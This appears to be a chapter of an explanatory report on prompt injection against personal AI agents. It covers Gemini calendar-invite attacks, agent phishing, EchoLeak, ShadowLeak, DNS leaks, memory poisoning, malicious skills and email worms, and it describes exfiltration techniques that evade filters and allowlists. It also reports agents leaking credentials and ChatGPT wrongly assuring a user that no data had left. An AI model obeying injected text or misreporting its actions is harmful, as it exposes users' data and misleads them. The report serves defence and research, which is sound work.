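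*LivePI* tested a live OpenClaw agent with test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and found that attacks worked best through group chat. All five models obeyed every order that a stranger posted in a group, but at most a fifth of those sent by email. Zhao and colleagues traced part of the cause to OpenClaw's code, which tagged emails and files as tool output but tagged messages from everyone in a group as user messages. A stranger's order therefore looked to the model like one from the owner. The group messages also addressed the agent directly, so the tags may not explain the whole gap. A provider can fix the tagging in ordinary software, without training a better model.

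### Calendar invitations sent to Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) thoroughly tested attacks through calendar invitations on live products. Using only their own accounts, they attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The three work at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach.

Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the emailed invitation. With the first setting, a stranger's event enters the calendar before the victim does anything. The researchers expected most people to keep the default. They also noted Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it.

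The attackers put their instruction in the event's title. When the victim asked about upcoming events, a calendar agent fetched the titles and passed them to the orchestrator, the main model that plans a task and calls on specialised agents for Gmail, Google Home and other services. Google had tried to contain these agents by letting only the orchestrator launch them and by keeping each one's working context private. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's answer, which included the attackers' title. The title was written to look like the end of the calendar data followed by a request from the user.

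Many of the titles contained instructions for Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thanks". That reply began a new turn, in which the orchestrator could launch a different agent, so an attacker could use a calendar entry to open a flat's windows. On Android, Gemini could also open other apps. The researchers used this to stream the victim's video through Zoom, find the phone's rough location, and send out meeting titles and the subject line of an email.

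They rated 14 scenarios:

| Scenario | Risk without defences | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive replies, switching on a boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
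| Disinformation planted in the assistant's memory | Low | Very low |

The paper says 73% of the threats are rated high or above, but only 10 of the 14 it lists have that rating, which is 71%. It describes the worm and the phishing as extensions of attacks the researchers had run, and takes the disinformation case from earlier work.

Each rating combines impact with likelihood, using a method adapted from a security standard for cars. Nearly every scenario scored "very likely" because the attacker needed only a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day's preparation. The likelihood score therefore reflects how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it succeeds. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that the attack may not activate, since the victim has to ask about their events. The lower ratings in the last column are also estimates. The researchers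 assumed a package of defences and judged that defeating it would take AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of work.

A user who checked the calendar might still have missed the malicious title. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the interface showed only five events, so a sixth could be hidden under "Show more" while Gemini still read it.

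The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to respond. In a reply printed in the paper, Google listed new confirmations for sensitive actions, better removal of suspicious links and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and concluded that the defences held. It called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products. The confirmations seem the most durable change, because they do not depend on recognising an attacker's wording.

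Gemini Spark came out the following year with a newer model, a different harness and more power to act, so the attacks and the fixes may not apply to it.

### Phishing an agent

The security company Varonis sent an agent the kind of email that office workers receive every week, which looks less strange to a reader than a calendar entry that gives orders to Gemini. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy that managed a Gmail inbox full of invented company data. One part of Pinchy sorted the mail and planned a response, and another carried out the plan with a browser, a command line and Google's office tools.

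Varonis tested Pinchy with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, using two sets of standing instructions. One covered only productivity. The stricter set also included a warning about phishing and required the agent to verify the sender's identity before acting on a request.

In the first test, someone claiming to be Dan, the team lead, wrote from an outside Gmail account about an urgent fault and asked for access to a test system. Pinchy searched the mailbox and replied with Amazon cloud keys, database passwords and server logins. In the second, someone claiming to be a colleague working from home asked for the week's customer export to finish a presentation. Pinchy sent the records of 247 business customers, including contact details and contract dates. It failed both tests under both sets of instructions.

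Pinchy did better against the classic tricks. When an email offered it a $100 gift card, it opened the phishing site under the productivity instructions and entered made-up login details, then recognised the fraud after the site rejected them. Under the stricter instructions it refused at once. The last email asked it to connect a malicious timesheet app through a real Google consent screen, like the one the renter used to approve her agent. Pinchy checked the app's redirect address, visited the site, judged it suspicious and stopped before consenting. Varonis gave only partial credit because visiting a phishing site is itself risky.

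Pinchy could inspect a web address, but it had no information about how Dan normally behaved. GPT-5.4 was more cautious than the other model about typing information into unfamiliar sites, but Varonis found both equally susceptible to messages that seemed to come from a colleague. Four staged emails are too few to establish a failure rate, and Varonis sells data security. The result is still troubling because "Dan" wrote from the wrong address, so Pinchy had the evidence it needed and had been instructed to check it.

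### When the agent believes a lie

Varonis calls its attack "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from indirect prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions in a stranger's text. In agent phishing, the agent carries out the user's genuine instructions but acts on false information.

Suppose the renter has asked her agent to pay the deposit once the landlord sends his bank details. An email arrives in the landlord's name with a thief's account number, and the agent sends the deposit there. The agent has used the email as information, as its training intends, and not as an order from the renter, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not have protected her deposit. Many attacks combine false information with an instruction, as when someone pretends to be "Dan" and asks the agent for passwords.

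Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested whether existing defences detect false claims of permission. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that the company had already authorised the user's assistant to reply. Two of Meta's injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

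That test was hard for the classifiers because they saw only the email, and whether the assistant had permission depended on what the user had said. The researchers make the same point. Any filter that examines messages in isolation has the same weakness.

Training a model to resist injection did not help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that falsely claimed permission, and a version trained against injection replied to 88%. Both models replied almost as often to the emails without the claim, which suggests that they were poor at staying within the user's limits with or without a false claim.

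Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, almost never replied to the original emails, but 96.7% of attacks succeeded once an automated attacker could revise its emails after each failure. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside the quoted thread. The model had flagged a plain claim of permission as an injection, but it treated the forged message as the user's own instruction.

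Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer a proof that some failures are unavoidable. The proof uses two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the user's manager really approved a request, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. Making the agent more suspicious lowers the chance that it carries out the attack and raises the chance that it blocks the genuine request by the same amount.

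The proof applies only when the agent cannot check the claim. An agent may be able to tell the two situations apart by verifying a cryptographic signature from the sender, looking at company records or asking the user, though interrupting the user is somewhat inconvenient. The researchers accept that how often an agent faces situations it cannot tell apart depends on the checks available, so the "always" in their title is a forecast about very autonomous agents.

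Clear limits can help when nobody is lying. In another of their experiments, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases when it had no explicit rule, and never when the user had said that outside messages needed approval. Varonis's stricter instructions were harder to follow. An agent can easily see that an address is outside the company, but verifying Dan's identity takes judgement, which an urgent story can distort.

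### What filtering hidden text can stop

A filter can compare what a person would see with what the model is about to receive, and remove any text the person wouldn't see. That would take the white paragraph out of the lease and the invisible instruction out of the October invoices. Giving the model a screenshot of a page instead of its underlying text has a similar effect, though very faint text may still get through. Both methods can also remove hidden text from legitimate emails and web pages, such as preview lines and descriptions for screen readers, but an agent can usually do without it.

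Such a filter would have let through the calendar titles sent to Gemini and the group messages sent to OpenClaw, because their text was visible. A classifier that looks for suspicious commands might catch those. The October invoices would still have been fake without their hidden instructions, and an agent authorized to pay bills might have paid them.

Neither kind of filter would catch the email with the thief's account number, because its text is visible and contains no instructions to the agent. An honest landlord who had changed banks could send the same words. To tell the two apart, the agent or the renter needs to check outside the email, for instance by calling the landlord on a number the renter already had.

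## How stolen data leaves the service

A successful injection does not always lead to theft. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", listed three things that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

The attack on the renter's lease works only because her agent can search her mailbox, reads a PDF that an attacker has altered, and can send email. If she had given it the lease but not her mailbox, it would have no bank statements to attach. If it never opened anything written by other people, the hidden paragraph would not reach the model. If it could write drafts but not send them or contact other servers, the statements would stay in her drafts folder unless she sent the draft herself.

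Providers seldom impose these limits outright because each one also removes much of the reason for having the agent. Meta later based a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, on the same idea. The trifecta is a condition only for data theft. An injected instruction can still make an agent that cannot send data out delete mail or give the renter bad advice.

### Six exits

| Exit | How the data leaves | What the user loses if the provider blocks it |
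|---|---|---|
| Sending email | In the message or an attachment | Replies, invitations and most other correspondence |
| Posting publicly | In a post or comment that the attacker reads | Help with social accounts |
| Sharing a document | The agent gives the attacker's account access to a file | Work on files with other people |
| Fetching a web address | The agent adds the data to the address it requests | Much of the agent's research on the web |
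| Loading an image | The app showing the agent's answer requests a picture from an address that contains the data | Pictures, maps and charts from other sites |
| Low-level network lookups | The data forms part of a domain name that the agent's computer looks up | Programs that need to find other computers by name |

A provider can try to block only the harmful uses of email, public posts and document sharing, but this is difficult. It could let the agent email only people the user already knows, but that would not help if the attacker is using a known contact's mailbox, such as the landlord's. According to Mathrubhumi, Muse's Sentinel instead holds outgoing email for approval. A public post has no particular recipient to check, so the provider has to judge the text itself. The agent can share a document without sending a file, by changing who can open it. If the attacker can already open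 a shared document, the agent can leak data by writing in it.

An agent can also send data out through the web addresses it opens, though this is less obvious because people think of opening a page as receiving information. To open a page, the browser sends the site the page's full address, which can include extra text after the site's name, and websites commonly log these addresses. If an agent adds the renter's bank balance to an address on the attacker's site and opens it, the attacker can read the balance in the log, even if the page is blank.

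Images can leak data the same way, except that the app displaying the answer makes the request automatically. Messaging apps can also request ordinary links automatically. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of a link as soon as it appears in a message, so an agent's reply can leak data before the user clicks anything.

### EchoLeak: an image in the answer

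Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak data by sending an employee a single email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how several defences failed one after another.

The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the malicious email as relevant. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office topics. The email's instructions led Copilot to choose the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the address of an image. When the employee's browser requested the image, the request sent the information out. "Zero-click" means the employee did not have to click anything, although they did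 have to use Copilot.

Microsoft's classifier screened incoming text for injections but missed this email, which read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter was supposed to remove outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing them. The last barrier was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a web page may load images. The list excluded the attacker's domain but included Microsoft Teams, and a Teams service would fetch any address the browser gave it. The browser therefore contacted an approved Microsoft domain, and Microsoft's server passed the data to the attacker.

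The attack could expose anything in Copilot's input, including the chat history and any emails or files it had retrieved. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. It said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Microsoft began stripping outside content of embedded images and the type of link used in the attack. Microsoft also reportedly let customers keep outside messages out of some Copilot answers. That option separates strangers' text from company files, but Copilot may then miss an email the employee needs.

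### ShadowLeak: a request from the provider's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. In June 2025, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware found that an email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research leak data from a connected Gmail account.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the researchers' first attempts failed. The agent recognised a plain request to send out personal data as malicious. When the researchers disguised the request better, the agent still treated the web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. They eventually got the model to encode the data first by presenting this as a security measure. The software that opened web pages then received a string of characters that did not look like personal data and sent the request.

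In Radware's demonstration, the user asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee. Deep Research found the employee's name and address in a genuine email and sent them to the researchers' server. An attacker could have asked for other contents of the mailbox. Radware argues that the same method would work through Google Drive, Outlook, Teams and other connectors, though its demonstration used only Gmail.

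Radware reports that the final version of the email succeeded in every repeated test. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces much of the email and gives a success rate of 50%. Radware had several versions, which may explain the difference. Either rate would be useful to a thief who can send the same email to thousands of people.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its account later that month.

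In EchoLeak, the employee's browser requested the image, so security software on the laptop or the office network had a chance to record the request. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers fetched the mail from Google and then contacted the attacker's server directly. None of that traffic passed through the user's device or the employer's network, so security tools there could not inspect it. The user's laptop only exchanged encrypted messages with ChatGPT, as it would in any session, and Google could see only an authorised connector reading mail.

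Babo and Nakibly of Radware concluded that a business customer would find such a theft nearly impossible to detect, according to The Record. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but the path of the data, which leaves from the provider's servers, supports the claim. The same problem applies to Muse, Spark and dots when they run on their providers' servers. A user may learn of a theft only if the provider keeps a record of outgoing requests and shares it.

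One advantage of hosting is that the agents' traffic leaves through the provider's machines, so the provider can monitor it and block a newly discovered route out for all its users at once.

### A leak through domain-name lookups

ChatGPT can run Python programs in a container, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. OpenAI had blocked these programs from connecting directly to the internet, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that they could still send data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

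When a computer needs the address for a name, it sends a query to a nearby DNS server. If that server doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the server responsible for the domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and see the names that computers look up within the domain. A program can therefore send data to an attacker by putting it at the front of a name in the attacker's domain and looking up that name, without ever connecting to the attacker's server. OpenAI had left DNS lookups available as part of the container's normal operation.

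This attack required the victim to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps one advertised online as a way to unlock paid features, or to open a malicious GPT (GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that people can build and share). In Check Point's demonstration, a GPT posed as a personal doctor. When the user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. An attacker could take such a summary instead of the whole file because it is shorter and therefore easier to send through a low-bandwidth channel like DNS.

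The user then asked whether the data had gone anywhere, and ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not. Check Point explains that the model operated as if the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the DNS lookups as a transfer, and the usual request for the user's approval never appeared. DNS replies could also carry commands back into the container, which let the researchers control it remotely without going through the chat.

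OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March.

### Closing the exit

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, but an email could still give the agent instructions. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products with similar leaks since 2023 and says that their makers likewise usually closed the route by which data left.

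A blocked network connection stays blocked even if an attacker deceives the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instructions came from the user, the defences against injection had nothing unusual to detect. Limits on which servers the agent could contact and which files it could read would have stopped the theft.

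*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) also found that network controls worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. The researchers ran an agent 480 times against malicious web pages, and it leaked data in about 89% of runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The agent used a small model, so the 89% is a poor guide to how often commercial agents would leak data. The advantage of network controls probably holds for other models, since a network block does not depend on the model's judgement.

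It is difficult to find every route by which data can leave. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak that Radware had within two months of the fix. ChatGPT could no longer change a web address, but it could still open addresses exactly as an email listed them. The attacker could list a separate address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT then spelled out the data through the order in which it opened them. Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

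OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so it is unlikely to have recorded an address containing the renter's bank balance. For other addresses, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because many such sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. It also worried that frequent warnings would teach people to click through them.

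This rule still leaves a small gap. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that an attacker with enough pages in the crawler's index could assign a meaning to each one. A choice among 36 pages carries about five bits (log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2). A six-digit sign-in code contains about 20 bits, so four visits could leak it, while a full page of text sent one character at a time would take thousands. The rule is therefore much better at protecting documents than short secrets. Blocking repeat visits to the same page would narrow the gap.

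Data can leak even through approved destinations. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026), published a year after EchoLeak, described another leak through images in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which required the victim to click a link. Microsoft made images in an answer harmless only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested them. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search would fetch an address from the attacker's site, much as Teams had in EchoLeak. Microsoft has since patched this flaw too.

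Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which has to contact Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file contained a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used it to upload the user's files there. The network filter let them through because Anthropic's servers were on its list of approved destinations. Anthropic now describes each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", since approving a domain allows everything an agent can do there. It fixed the problem by also checking whose account each request uses.

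New ways for data to leave will probably keep appearing as providers add connectors, browsers and ways to run code, because each addition gives the agent more places to send data. A provider may also fail to apply a good fix everywhere. Embrace The Red found that OpenAI's early protection against image leaks was missing from ChatGPT's iOS and macOS apps. In November 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a Muse user's chats. Some leaks may not need a route to the internet. In September 2026, Check Point reported a leak between different users' accounts.

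Controls on web addresses, images and lookups would not stop the attack on the renter's lease, because her bank statements would be attached to an email she had asked for, addressed to her real landlord. The provider cannot block such emails and still let the agent answer her mail, so a person or a program has to check the attachments before the email is sent.

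## How a takeover persists and spreads

An always-on agent saves text and programs from one task and reuses them in later ones, so a single malicious email can affect what the agent does weeks later, even if the user has deleted the email. With a basic chatbot, an attacker's instructions are gone once the user closes the chat.

In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) reports that he asked Muse to archive the files it could see, and it sent 6.8 gigabytes of them to his Google Drive. Muse's memory is stored as plain text, with one short file for facts, preferences and commitments, and dated files for daily notes. James also counted about 68 skills, each a set of written instructions for one kind of job, usually with a small program to help carry it out.

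Muse can also write its own tools and run scheduled tasks, according to Sheasha. A scheduled task is a saved request that the harness runs at a set time, such as checking for new bills every Monday.

A false memory affects the agent only when a request brings it up. A malicious scheduled task runs without any request, so it could send each new bank statement to the attacker. A tool is ordinary code, so if an attacker gets the agent to write a malicious one, it will do the same thing every time it runs, and the attacker won't have to deceive the model again.

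### One false memory, from writing to use

Suppose an attacker emails the renter in her landlord's name to say that his email address has changed. Her agent, which sorts new mail as it arrives, saves a note of the new address. Nothing else happens until May, when she asks the agent to send the landlord her latest payslips. The harness searches the agent's memory for notes about the landlord and adds the saved note to the model's input, so the model addresses the email to the attacker.

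The agent failed to distinguish what the renter had told it from what a stranger had told it. The email was tagged as tool output when it first reached the model. Unless the memory system records the source of each note, that tag is lost by May, and nothing marks the false address as different from the other facts stored about her.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, formalizes the problem. Let *M*ₜ be the agent's memory after session *t*, and *x*ₜ the user's request in that session. Before the session starts, the harness uses the memory system's search, ρ, to retrieve *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). An attacker who gets text into *M* once can influence *c* in every later session whose request matches that text, without contacting the user again. In a chatbot without memory, nothing carries over between sessions because *M* is always empty.

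*When Agents Remember Too Much* tested GhostWriter, an attack like the one on the renter, on five existing memory systems, each with four models. The researchers first gave every agent a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, so that the false memory had to compete with genuine ones. They then ran 16 scenarios five times each. The agents saved about 98% of the malicious entries. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a later request retrieved the malicious entry about 94% of the time. Agents that retrieved a malicious entry acted on it about 60% of the time on average.

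Two of the systems, Mem0 and ExpeL, resisted the attack somewhat better because they rewrite text before saving it, which sometimes removes the attack. The rates probably overstate the danger to a typical user, since the researchers matched each later request to the planted memory, while a real attacker has to guess what the user will ask. The models tested were also small, and Muse, Spark and dots do not use any of the five memory systems.

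*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found a similar average success rate, about 50%, across six classes of memory attack on two agents. The more readily an agent saved and consulted memories, the more often attacks succeeded. This is a problem for personal agents, because much of their appeal is that they remember things.

An obvious defence is to check each memory before saving it. The GhostWriter researchers built three policies of increasing strictness. In the middle one, a separate model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on its origin, trustworthiness, type and utility. Ordinary code then calculates two numbers:

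- usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust
- vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent saves the memory only if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction in a stranger's email scores 1.0 for type and 0.2 for origin, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and the policy rejects it. The landlord's false address counts as contact information, which scores only 0.1 for type. Its vulnerability is 0.08, and the agent will save it if the scoring model rates it as essential, even with no trust. The policy is therefore much better at blocking malicious instructions than false information.

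The strictest policy should do better here because it directly tests whether a memory could redirect the user's messages. When the agent retrieves a memory, a second check drops claims from outsiders that the agent can't verify. The researchers report that these defences greatly reduced the attack's success while making the agents only slightly less useful. The same checks could also block honest updates, such as a landlord's new address.

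### A leak planted in ChatGPT's memory

In November 2025 the security company Tenable showed that a web page could make ChatGPT leak data in every later conversation. ChatGPT used a separate model, which identified itself as SearchGPT, to browse the web. This model had no access to the user's memories, so a malicious page should not have been able to steal private data through it.

The separation between SearchGPT and ChatGPT failed because ChatGPT reads SearchGPT's answers. The researchers got SearchGPT to end an answer with further instructions, and ChatGPT followed them as part of its own conversation. In the memory demonstration, ChatGPT saved a note that the user wanted every response to send out private information. From then on, it sent out private information whenever the user wrote to it.

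Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that ChatGPT adds saved memories to the provider's standing instructions, so a poisoned memory may carry more weight than the web page it came from.

The memory demonstration used GPT-4o. Tenable confirmed that several of its attacks also succeeded against GPT-5, and it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven flaws it had found. ChatGPT's models have changed several times since then. ChatGPT also showed a notice when it updated its memory, so an attentive user might have spotted the attack.

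A planted memory can also give an attacker continuing control. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes a demonstration from October 2024 in which a memory directed ChatGPT to keep fetching new instructions from GitHub. Whoever controlled the page could change the instructions at any time without sending the victim anything else. If the agent runs scheduled tasks, the attacker might not have to wait for the user to start a conversation.

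### Altering a Muse user's memory

On 20 November 2026, the security firm NebuSec published its work on Muse. In a laboratory test, one malicious web page could alter a user's conversations and memories and copy them to an outside server without the user being asked to approve, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026).

*Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) identifies three boundaries that failed. A flaw in Muse's built-in browser let a web page run code inside the agent's container. Sentinel, which checks outgoing traffic, misclassified certain requests and let data out. A flaw in the Linux kernel, which the container shares with the rest of the VM, let the researchers take over the whole VM, giving them access to the user's stored credentials and Sentinel. They did not get into the host computer or other users' machines.

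*ИИ больше нельзя верить* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the kernel exploits worked in more than 99.9% of tests, so an attacker would rarely have failed at that stage.

Unlike the attacks on ChatGPT, this one started from a software flaw and did not need to manipulate the model. Code running in the container could presumably change the memory files directly, so a policy that checks what the model proposes to save, like those tested against GhostWriter, would not detect the change.

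NebuSec said each of Muse's controls had worked as designed. That seems inconsistent with Sentinel letting private chats through, but Meta's design did confine the damage to one user.

NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed all the exploits before publication. Meta had not confirmed this or commented when The Hacker News covered the research on 21 November. NebuSec presented no evidence of attacks on real users, but did not say in its account whether anyone reached user data before the fixes. Fixing a browser or kernel does not restore an agent's memory if someone has already altered it.

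### Skills as a supply chain

An attacker can also mount a supply-chain attack by putting malicious instructions in a skill that people then install. The model receives the skill's text as guidance on how to do a job, so it is more likely to follow those instructions than ones in the body of an email. Any program that comes with the skill may run with the agent's access to files and accounts.

OpenClaw users can get skills from ClawHub, a marketplace where other users publish them. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used an automated tester to rewrite ten malicious skills, aiming to make the malicious step look like a necessary part of the user's task. The tester recorded which tools an agent used after each attempt and kept the versions that produced new behaviour. It found working versions of all ten skills when OpenClaw ran on the model Kimi K2.5, and of nine with Claude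 Opus 4.6.

The experiment shows that an attacker can test an attack on a private copy of the agent before publishing anything. It does not measure how many skills on ClawHub are malicious.

ClawHub scans skills for suspicious wording, but such scans are crude. One scan flagged a skill that was a guide to protecting agents from attack, because it contained text typical of prompt injection. The accompanying assessment found the guide consistent with its stated purpose and suggested checking that its sample attacks were clearly labeled. A scan before installation also can't catch a remote tool that changes later. Zhang and colleagues describe a security scanner that returns genuine results until the user trusts it, then returns malicious instructions.

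Meta restricts this route by writing the skills for Muse's built-in connectors itself, in cooperation with each outside service, so the renter can use Gmail without having to trust an anonymous publisher. But Muse can also write its own connectors for other services. If it relies on a stranger's documentation, the stranger may be able to influence the code.

Administrators control custom apps in ChatGPT's business workspaces, but a user can give an agent a skill directly without an administrator's approval. The attack on Claude Cowork that uploaded a user's files to the attacker's account began with a malicious skill file disguised as a Word document.

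### From one agent to the next

In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm for AI email assistants. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one victim to the next. Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, consisted of instructions in an email that directed the assistant to do something harmful, such as leaking data or sending spam, and to include the same instructions in its outgoing mail.

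The victim's assistant kept the email in a database that it searched when it wrote replies. When the assistant used that email to write a later reply, it copied the email's instructions into the reply. The recipient's assistant then stored them too, and could pass them on in the same way.

ZombieAgent, Radware's attack on ChatGPT, copied itself and planted instructions in the assistant's memory, so the instructions no longer depended on the assistant finding a particular email. In December 2025, AgentHopper spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. Both were researchers' demonstrations, and neither shows that a worm has spread among the public.

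Whether such a worm could spread widely depends on how many new infections each existing one causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an infected agent writes to 20 people, a tenth of them use a vulnerable agent, and the attack works on half of those. Each infection then causes one more on average (20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1), and the outbreak grows if that average is above one. The risk therefore rises as more people use similar agents. A post in a busy group chat could also reach far more than 20 people.

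An infected agent also sends messages from the victim's real account, so they would pass a filter that admits only known senders, and the recipient has less reason to doubt them. Requiring the user to approve each outgoing email would slow a worm considerably if the user reads the drafts and can see the copied instructions.

A provider can also look for outgoing messages that closely resemble incoming ones, a sign that text is copying itself. This works only after the first infection, and attackers can vary their wording, so the provider has to keep updating the detector.

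### How far documented attacks have gone

Oleg Brodt and colleagues, in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, divide an attack into seven stages and apply them to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their list gives these totals:

| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Attacks, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious text reaches the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model goes past its restrictions | 33 |
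| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model reveal what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions remain available for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new orders | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, apps or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker steals data or does other harm | 36 |

No attack reached more than five stages. Nine reached five and another 13 reached four. None of the three attacks from 2023 reached even four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then did.

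The researchers chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, so the totals don't measure how common such attacks are. The persistence figure also combines very different cases. In nine of the 17, including EchoLeak, the malicious text stayed in an email, document or similar source until the application fetched it. The researchers class only six as attacks on an application's long-term memory, which can affect conversations unrelated to the original message.

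### Clearing out a compromised agent

If the renter suspects that someone has tampered with her agent, she should pause it, then remove any scheduled tasks, skills and tools she doesn't recognise, because deleting the malicious email is not enough.

Memory is the hardest part to clean because a well-made false entry looks like a real one. The renter may not know her landlord's email address by heart, so she could miss a false one. Asking the agent which entries are false won't help much, since those entries may shape its answer. Wiping the whole memory is safer, though she then has to teach the agent everything again.

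If each entry shows its date and source, she can instead delete only what the agent saved after the malicious email arrived. Muse's dated memory files could help. But an intruder who can edit the files, as NebuSec could, can also falsify the dates. In that case, only an earlier copy kept outside the VM would show what had changed.

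## How often injection attacks succeed against current models

Poisoned memories, leaked mailboxes and email worms usually begin when a model obeys text written by a stranger. Researchers measure how often this happens by staging attacks, and their results vary widely. In September 2026 Anthropic published success rates for a single model that ranged from 0.1% to 57%, depending mostly on the setting and the attacker.

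### How a test is built

The renter's lease would make a typical test. The user's task is to answer the landlord, the planted content is the hidden paragraph in the PDF, and the attacker's goal is to get her bank statements. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether it sent the statements and whether it replied properly to the landlord. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The program also checks the reply because an agent that never opened attachments would resist every attack of this kind but couldn't do tasks that depend on them.

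AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, helped to establish this format. It combined 97 user tasks with various attackers' goals to make 629 security tests.

A fixed attack is a text that testers write once and run unchanged against every model. Fixed attacks take little work to run and make models easy to compare, but developers can train against known attacks, so a good score may not carry over to new ones. In an adaptive attack, a person or program revises the text based on the model's responses. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive program that tries and combines many techniques already known to work.

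In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, reported that the strongest existing attack on the AgentDojo benchmark worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, developed for that model, worked 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five goals, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

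Some tests also include only scenarios in which the agent encounters the planted text, which is how Anthropic selects its browser scenarios. These tests measure the chance that an attack works once the agent has read it, which is higher than the chance that a given malicious email or page will succeed.

### The latest rates

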